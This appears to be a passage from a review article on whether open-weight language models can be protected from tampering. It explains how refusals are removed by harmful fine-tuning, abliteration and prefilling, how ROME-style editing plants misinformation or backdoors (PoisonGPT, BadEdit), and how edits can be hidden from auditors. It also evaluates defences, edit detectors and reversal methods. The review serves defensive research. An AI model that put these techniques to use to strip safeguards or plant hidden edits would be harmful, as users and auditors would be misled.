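$$\max_s\; H(M_s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad U(M_s)\ge 0.9\,U(M).$$

H is the model's score on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. An automated judge rates each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. U is the share of MMLU-Pro questions the model answers correctly.

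The limit on lost utility excludes attacks that badly damage the model. Without it, the search selected a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model may comply with a harmful request without being able to help much. The limit may also exclude some attacks that would be good enough for a narrow purpose. Harmfulness rose further when the researchers allowed a 20 per cent loss.

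All 21 models reached a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Training the model on harmful examples framed as jailbreaks, which teaches it to give in to that framing, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. The smallest models scored somewhat lower, mainly because their harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

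In a preliminary test, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to attack as smaller ones. Neither had an added defence, so the test does not show whether defences work better on larger models. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* reports that its writer knew of no rigorous study of whether they do.

TAR did best of the five published defences. It lowered the worst case by 0.12, and after the harmful attacks its model still refused 38 per cent of requests on average, compared with 10 per cent for the undefended model. TAR's advantage was larger under a second automated judge, with an average harmfulness of 0.41 against 0.76. But few people would choose TAR's model for legitimate work, because even before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 without the defence and 0.10 for guessing. Accepting correct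 answers in the wrong format raised its score only to 0.24.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings from the original papers. None withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. These failures are weaker evidence than the attacks on released models, because a defence may need different settings for each model. The researchers found no benefit from one of the seven, RSN-Tune, even when they ran its developers' code.

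They therefore searched for better settings for two of the defences and tested the tuned versions against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. This time the defences helped. Booster, which trains a model so that a step of harmful training has less effect, reduced harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. A variant of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on another Llama model. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with either defence, tuned or not.

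An attacker who has downloaded the weights has no reason to stop after 64 steps or dilute the harmful data. The weak attack more closely resembles a company training on a dataset that contains a few bad examples, or a customer hiding harmful examples among harmless ones to get them past a provider's checks. Booster could be useful in both cases.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are defences against fine-tuning, but an attacker who only wants to stop a model refusing may not need to train it. Kuo and colleagues tried two known attacks on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Abliteration edits the weights directly to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, while prefilling gets around a refusal by supplying the start of the answer.

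The table gives success rates before and after abliteration on three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper reports the attack success rate against it on HarmBench as 33 per cent in one place and 77 per cent in another. Prefilling alone raised the success rate by at most 9 percentage points on this model, but from 1 to 34 per cent on a small Qwen model with SEAM.

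A request counted as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the edit worked on it. An attacker with the weights can try that many, but Kuo and colleagues also tested attacks that used fewer versions. Ten versions, chosen in advance using separate requests, did nearly as well against SEAM as all 96. Against TAR, their success rate was about three-fifths to four-fifths of the rate for all 96.

The researchers trained both defences themselves, which may have put TAR at a disadvantage. Their simulated attacks lasted 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original work. They also used TAR to protect refusals, for which its developers had reported only a small benefit.

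Others have found the same weakness. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one whose developers had built safety into pretraining. Attacks that needed no training substantially increased harmful answers. Nor have ordinary refusals become uniformly harder to remove from newer open-weight models, as Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*

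Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. On a Gemma model with a billion weights, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93 to 49 per cent. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80 to 64 per cent, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76 to 55 per cent. The Gemma model with ART alone refused 11 per cent of harmless requests, whereas the original refused none.

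They then compared the two kinds of attack on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, using a different judge from the one behind the earlier table.

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67% |

ART did nothing against fine-tuning, and TAR did more against fine-tuning than against abliteration. Each defence therefore worked best against the attack its training simulated, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to resist new kinds of attack. SEAM barely hindered fine-tuning in this test, where the attack used a low learning rate and mostly harmless data. SEAM's developers had also found that it protected least against the gentlest attack.

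### Knowledge that is still there

These defences fail so easily because they are applied to models that have already learned the dangerous material. They train the model to refuse, to give nonsense or to react badly to further training, but much of the knowledge stays in the weights. An attacker only has to recover it, which is much easier than teaching it to the model from scratch.

Qi and colleagues reasoned that if a model has truly lost some information, training it on data without that information should not bring it back. To test this, they trained the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. They also trained the TAR model on biology text that its developers had meant it to remember, and its score on hazardous biology largely recovered. This result is a little less conclusive, because general biology might help a model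 work out some of the answers.

Abliteration is stronger evidence because it involves no training from which the model could learn the answers. But the judges in Kuo and colleagues' tests rated whether answers were harmful, not whether they were accurate, and a model can comply confidently while getting the details wrong.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection must remove harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals. Hossain and colleagues found that every model they tested was vulnerable, but they tested none trained without the dangerous material, so their finding does not extend to models trained on filtered data.

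### Losing safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Hossain and colleagues trained models on 1,350 book excerpts, with no harmful examples added, and the models became more willing to answer harmful requests. An undefended Llama model with 8 billion weights had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after this training, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attacks. One defence, CRL, lowered the average after training on the excerpts to 0.26 but did not change the average after deliberate attacks.

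Those figures probably overstate the damage from a typical accident, because the software again chose the most harmful of 40 combinations of settings. A company that trains once with sensible settings would usually lose less. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively little damage. The damage was much greater when the data taught a model to answer harmless requests that it had previously refused, because the model could learn to refuse less in general. This is a problem for honest users, who may fine-tune a model because it is too cautious. A poisons hotline, for instance, needs a model that will discuss overdoses.

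*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for the accidental loss. Refusal training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights, so that unrelated training easily disturbs it. How closely the new data resembles the safety training data may also matter.

Accidents are easier to prevent than attacks because the person doing the training wants to keep the safeguards. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes a defence that works during fine-tuning, so that a model can learn a new task without losing its refusals. An attacker would leave it out, but a hospital or a provider's fine-tuning service would have good reason to use it. *TamperTest* tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which could also help a user stop before the safeguards fail.

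Qi and colleagues distinguish between protecting the average user from accidents and stopping every determined attacker. They count protection against accidents as progress, as long as developers do not present it as security against misuse.

### What honest users would lose

Fine-tuning lets a small organisation adapt a model to its own language, records or methods without training one from scratch. Casper and colleagues see the freedom to adapt models without central control as key to the benefits of open weights.

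None of the outside tests above measured how well a defended model can still learn legitimate tasks. SEAM's developers reported little loss, but SpecDef and DLR-Lock obstruct all training, which can cost honest users far more in total than attackers. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 people each spent $100 on fine-tuning a model and ten of them were malicious, a lock that multiplied the cost by 6.4, the estimate for DLR-Lock, would raise each bill to $640. The honest users would together pay an extra $5.4 million and the attackers an extra $5,400. One attacker could also publish the result for all the others, while most honest users have different data and would each have to pay.

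That might still be worthwhile if the lock prevented a catastrophe, but an extra $540 would hardly stop anyone capable of causing one. A much stronger lock might stop them, but it would also exclude most honest users.

Blocking only harmful training would be fairer, but like filtering, it depends on separating harmful subjects from legitimate ones. The second TAR model did poorly on basic biology, which suggests that a defence can weaken a model on related subjects even before anyone tries to train it further.

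If a model resists fine-tuning, some users could put examples or documents in its context instead. Others could use a provider's fine-tuning service if they can send it their data, though OpenAI is closing its self-serve version. Many would probably switch to an open-weight model that doesn't resist fine-tuning. Attackers can switch too, so a developer could lose honest users without reducing misuse much.

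Qi and colleagues offer a reason to accept some of these drawbacks. If models become more dangerous and nobody finds a meaningful safeguard for published weights, governments may heavily regulate or even ban open-weight models, and honest users would then lose far more than the ability to fine-tune a few of them. But this argument supports only defences that reduce misuse, because a defence that attackers can easily remove would inconvenience honest users and do little to persuade a government that open weights are safe.

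## Can stored facts and behaviours be protected from editing?

Someone with a model's weights can edit a single fact directly, much as abliteration weakens refusals. This may take only one statement of the new fact, whereas fine-tuning usually takes hundreds of examples or more.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

Much of the research on malicious editing uses Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the tokens of the landmark's name, which made the model much less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored its internal activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise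 lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. The most important activations were those of the MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated the last weight matrix of such a block, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that the block computes for a subject, and the value Wk is what the model retrieves about it. ROME moves the Space Needle to Paris in three steps:

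1. Find the landmark's key, k\*, by running the model on its name after 50 short random openings and averaging the results.
2. Search for a value, v\*, that would make the model say the Space Needle is in Paris if the block produced it. A penalty discourages values that also change what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. Change W so that k\* retrieves v\*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

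The new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}k_*},$$

where C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by k\* cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. For any other key k, the retrieved value moves in the same direction, scaled by

$$\frac{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

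In a toy example, each key has two numbers, C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0). The edit does not change the output for the key (0, 1), but the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 per cent of the change. An edit can therefore also affect subjects whose keys resemble the edited one.

In practice the spillover was modest. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, one at a time. The false answer became more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the original answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. An edit works in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

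### Editing as an attack

Meng and colleagues warned that people could use ROME to add misinformation or bias to a model. In July 2023 the French start-up Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, a version of EleutherAI's open-weight model GPT-J that it had edited with ROME to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company uploaded PoisonGPT to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the misspelled name "EleuterAI". The model behaved normally on other subjects, so a customer who ran an ordinary benchmark would have had little reason to suspect it.

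Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, tested such attacks more systematically on five small models. On Llama 3 8B, ROME raised the share of answers repeating everyday misinformation, such as a claim that vaccines contain microchips, from 1 to 90 per cent. Rewording the question lowered the success rate to 70 per cent. False claims in technical language were harder to insert, with a success rate of 52 per cent. Results also varied by model, and on Alpaca 7B ROME succeeded with only 45 per cent of the everyday claims.

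Inserting one prejudiced sentence could also make a model more biased on other subjects. After a sexist edit, Llama 3 8B gave more biased answers about race and religion as well as gender. This is worse than an isolated falsehood because a tester could find and correct the inserted sentence without noticing the wider effect.

The edits barely changed the model's general scores. On one set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 62.4 to 61.1 per cent, a drop that chance could explain. Chen and colleagues also report 99.6 per cent on school maths both before and after editing. That score is suspiciously high for this model, but the other tests support the same conclusion.

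Youssef, Zhao and colleagues collected further examples in their February 2025 position paper, *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*. BadEdit, for instance, inserts a backdoor into a model in about two minutes, using as few as 15 poisoned examples. A bank that used such a model to assess loans might approve any application containing the attacker's trigger words. Other researchers edited a model to spread a falsehood to unedited models in a group conversation.

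Youssef and colleagues also answer the objection that few people would encounter an edited model because most use hosted ones. Journalists and organisations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and their readers may never learn that a model helped write the text. An employee with access to a provider's weights could also edit a hosted model.

These are all demonstrations by researchers, and at least one attack is less effective on newer models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that BadEdit worked far less well on recent open-weight models than on GPT-2, where its developers had reported near-perfect success. The later layers of a deeper network may dilute a change made to only two layers. This is reassuring about BadEdit, but the ROME results on Llama 3 show that a newer architecture does not prevent editing in general.

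### Making an edit fail

"Un-editable" could mean that edits to a model fail, that they visibly damage it, or that they can be detected or reversed. Only a model on which edits fail is un-editable in the ordinary sense, and researchers have published very little on how to build one.

The closest result is in *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), which found that neither ROME nor MEMIT, a later method that can insert many facts at once, erases the original fact. The edited layer produces an exaggerated signal for the new answer, up to 35 times the normal strength in GPT-2 XL. Later attention layers then concentrate on that signal, and the model doesn't output the original answer.

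Different edits relied on many of the same entries in the weight matrix. Holmov and colleagues trained a mask that sets about a tenth of the entries to zero, targeting those that edits depend on most. When the mask was applied during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

Holmov and colleagues overstate the protection when they describe this as a practical way to lock a model. More than a third of edits still succeeded, and an attacker with the weights can remove the mask before editing. They could also edit another layer or use a different method. The researchers leave newer editors such as AlphaEdit to future work. The mask might help if an attacker could submit edits but not alter the software that applies them, though few services work this way.

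Other work offers even less protection for facts. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) defends refusals against automated searches for edits that remove them, but leaves comparisons with TAR and circuit breaking to future work. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that defences designed to stop fine-tuning attacks give mixed results against direct edits. One appeared to work mainly because its extra training had shifted the weights, not because of the secret prefix it was designed to rely on.

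*Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) finds that a measure of how many independent dimensions a model's features occupy predicts how easily people can edit the model. This measure could be used to compare models' vulnerability. The paper also describes an attack that changes a model's response to a single prompt of the attacker's choosing, without needing the training data. A tester who doesn't know the prompt would be very unlikely to find the edit by asking the model questions.

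### Relying on visible damage

Some edits do damage the model. A common measure of the damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average training loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In Holmov and colleagues' tests, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and a few edits pushed it above a million, which anyone using the model would notice.

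However, a 3-billion-weight Llama model rose only from 9.46 to 9.59 under ROME, and MEMIT left GPT-2 XL almost unchanged at 17.9. An attacker can also measure the damage before publishing and discard any edit that causes too much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that newer editing methods, including AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, have largely reduced the side effects. Accidental damage is likely to become a weaker safeguard still, because honest users want precise corrections and editing methods improve to meet that demand.

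In a position paper, Youssef and colleagues instead propose making the damage deliberate, with "conditionally editable" models that lose their general abilities if anyone edits them without a private key. The developer would keep the key or share it with trusted organisations. Youssef and colleagues give no method for building such a model and acknowledge that it may be difficult. The protection would have to make every useful edit without the key harmful, including edits by methods not yet invented. As with SEAM, an attacker could also start again from the original download.

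### Detecting an edited fact

Detecting edits is more promising because a model edited with ROME assigns unusually high probability to the edited facts. Holmov and colleagues found that the average probability of GPT-2 XL's answer was 0.87 for edited facts, compared with 0.045 for original ones.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) used this to train a simple classifier. For each fact, the classifier received the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt and the probabilities of its 1,000 most likely next tokens. It needed only 126 training examples, half of them edited. The table shows its F1 score on GPT-J, out of 100. F1 combines the share of edits caught with the share of flagged facts that had been edited. A classifier tested on an unedited model scored just under 50.

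| Editing method | Question-and-answer facts | Harder false statements |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 |

MEND and MALMEN use a second network, trained in advance, to predict the change to the weights. Their edits are subtler and so harder to detect. When the classifier used only the output probabilities, its score for MEND on the harder statements rose to 76.5, so its weakness was partly due to how it combined its evidence.

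The classifier also worked on an instruction-tuned relative of the model used to train it. An investigator can therefore edit a clean base model to create training examples, then examine a suspicious model derived from it. But the investigator has to guess which editing method the attacker used. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that such detectors do not generalise well to methods they were not trained on. An attacker who knows about the detector could also try to evade it by making the model less confident in the false answer, but none of these tests included such an attack.

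Even at its best score, the classifier would raise many false alarms in a search of a whole model. The score of 98.0 for ROME means that it caught 97.4 per cent of edited facts and wrongly flagged about 1.4 per cent of unedited ones. If an investigator checked 10,000 facts, ten of them edited, the classifier would find nearly all ten but also flag about 140 unedited ones. It would also miss any edited fact that the investigator didn't think to check.

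In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the need for a list by examining the weights. They trained part of a model to predict the inserted answer from the edited matrix, without a prompt. Its predictions were correct for 99 per cent of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and 91 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B. An investigator who recovers the answer "Glasgow" still has to work out what the editor moved there, but has far fewer possibilities to check.

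### Reversing an edit

The same paper describes a way to undo an edit without the original weights or any information about the change. As in spectral deformation, the method splits a weight matrix into components ordered by their singular values:

$$\hat W = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

ROME adds one strong component to make the new answer dominant, so much of the edit should appear among the largest terms. To remove the edit, the method deletes the k largest terms and keeps the rest. In GPT-2 XL, the largest term alone had almost the same direction as ROME's change, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several terms.

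The researchers tested 310 edits per model and compared the next token with the one the original model would have produced. The results use the best k for each model, which was between 11 and 15.

| Model | Original answer restored | Edited answer remains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |

After one edit made a model place the Hellenic Army's headquarters in Glasgow, the method restored the original answer, "Athens, Greece". It failed on an edited Qwen model, which still attributed the BMW 5 Series to Nissan after the repair. On Llama 3, deleting the components did not lower the edited model's scores on six language tests. The method is therefore fairly safe to try, and it takes little compute, but on the newer models it leaves a fifth or more of the original answers unrestored.

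Holmov and colleagues' mask can also reverse edits, though training it requires thousands of known edits. On facts absent from its training, it made the original answer more probable than the false one for 82 per cent of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and 68 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B. These results contradict the claim in *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* that weight edits are difficult to undo without access to the original model, at least for ROME and MEMIT.

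An owner who still has a trustworthy copy of the original model is better off reinstalling it than trying to reverse the edit. Reversal is more useful when someone has fine-tuned a model for months and then learns that the version they started from contained a malicious edit.

### What a comparison of weights reveals

If both versions of a model are available, an investigator can learn more from the difference between them. In February 2026, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, showed how to recover what somebody edited. For a single ROME edit, subtracting the old matrix from the new one and multiplying by C gives

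$$(\hat W-W)\,C = \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{\mathsf T}}{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of k\*, the key of the edited subject. The investigator can compute keys for a list of candidate names and see which one matches. With MEMIT, the investigator can also tell how many facts the editor changed by counting the independent rows.

In batches of 10 to 100 edits on three models, the method identified an average of 93 to 100 per cent of the subjects. Sun and colleagues then looked for the prompt on which the edited model had become much more certain than the original, and gave the original model that prompt to recover the original answer. For Llama 3 8B with 100 edits, the first guess was right 32 per cent of the time on one dataset and 7 per cent on another. Allowing 20 guesses raised the figures to 74 and 42 per cent. The candidate lists always contained the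 true subject and prompt, which a real investigator could not guarantee.

An auditor could use this to check that an update described as a correction did not also insert something else. But Sun and colleagues found a way to hide which subjects were edited, by mixing the keys of unrelated subjects into the update. In a batch of 100 MEMIT edits, this moved the true subjects from an average rank of 51, which is almost perfect, to 394, while the edits still succeeded 96 per cent of the time. A malicious editor could use the same method, although the comparison would still show that the weights had changed.

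### Hashes and signatures

Anyone who only needs to know whether a model file has changed can use a cryptographic hash function, a much older technique. The function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, often 64 characters long. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file match a given one. If the developer publishes the hash, a user can compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare the two.

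The hash must come from somewhere the attacker does not control, since whoever replaces the model on a website could also replace the hash beside it. The developer can solve this problem by digitally signing the hash with a private key, which lets anyone check the signature with the matching public key. Unlike the detectors, this check works for every editing method, however subtle the edit.

A signature identifies who published a file but doesn't verify that its contents are true. The publisher of PoisonGPT could have signed it with a valid key in the name of "EleuterAI", so users would also have to check whose key it was. If a developer's employee edited the model before release, the edited model would get a valid signature too. Checking the signature when the model is loaded would also miss bits that an attacker flips in memory later.

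Legitimate fine-tuning or compression also changes a model's hash, and these derived versions are where an attacker could most easily hide an edit. Youssef and colleagues note in a position paper that sharing platforms do not check whether an uploaded model results from the training its publisher describes. They propose such checks, along with voluntary badges for publishers who disclose their edits. Independent verification would be much stronger than badges, which depend on the publisher's honesty, but it might require repeating the training.

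Signing protects a user who wants the developer's version, but it doesn't stop people from changing their own copies. An attacker can ignore the failed signature check when using an edited model personally, or when running it behind a website that shows visitors only its answers.

### Corrections, repairs and personal data

Preventing all edits would also prevent useful ones. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* gives the example of a model that still names Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and needs to be updated to Friedrich Merz. The same formula can replace a correct name with a wrong one, and nothing in the weights shows which name is correct. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable difference in general test scores between models with harmful edits and models with corrections. The position paper cites a classifier that tries to separate benign edits from misinformation, bias and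 offensive content, but this classifier too needs a list of facts to examine.

Editing can also repair sabotage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* works through an example in which ROME removes a backdoor by breaking the link between the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. If an un-editable model turned out to have a backdoor, its users could not make this repair themselves. The developer could keep an editable master copy and issue a corrected version, but users would have to wait for it. Until then, a hospital that found an outdated dose in its copy could only put the correct dose in the model's context.

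Personal data is a harder case. A developer may want to edit out a private phone number that a model memorised, because retraining the whole model would be very expensive. But Holmov and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts without erasing them, so the number may still be in the model. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) reports recovering edited and supposedly forgotten information by splitting the same prompt into tokens in an unusual way, with no access to the original model. The tools that reverse malicious edits might also restore the number, since they work the same way whatever the reason for the edit.

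Publishing both versions can make the leak worse. An attacker with only the old model would hardly know where to start looking for private data, but comparing the versions can identify the people whose details the developer tried to remove. The attacker can then ask the old model about them. Sun and colleagues designed their camouflage to prevent this, so a technique that could hide a malicious edit from an auditor could also protect people's privacy.

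Editing is therefore a poor way to delete personal data from published weights, especially when people already have the earlier version. It is safer in a hosted model, where the provider can replace the old version and outsiders never see either set of weights. The provider would still need to test whether unusual prompts bring the information back. Removing the data before training avoids the problem, if the developer knows about the data in time.
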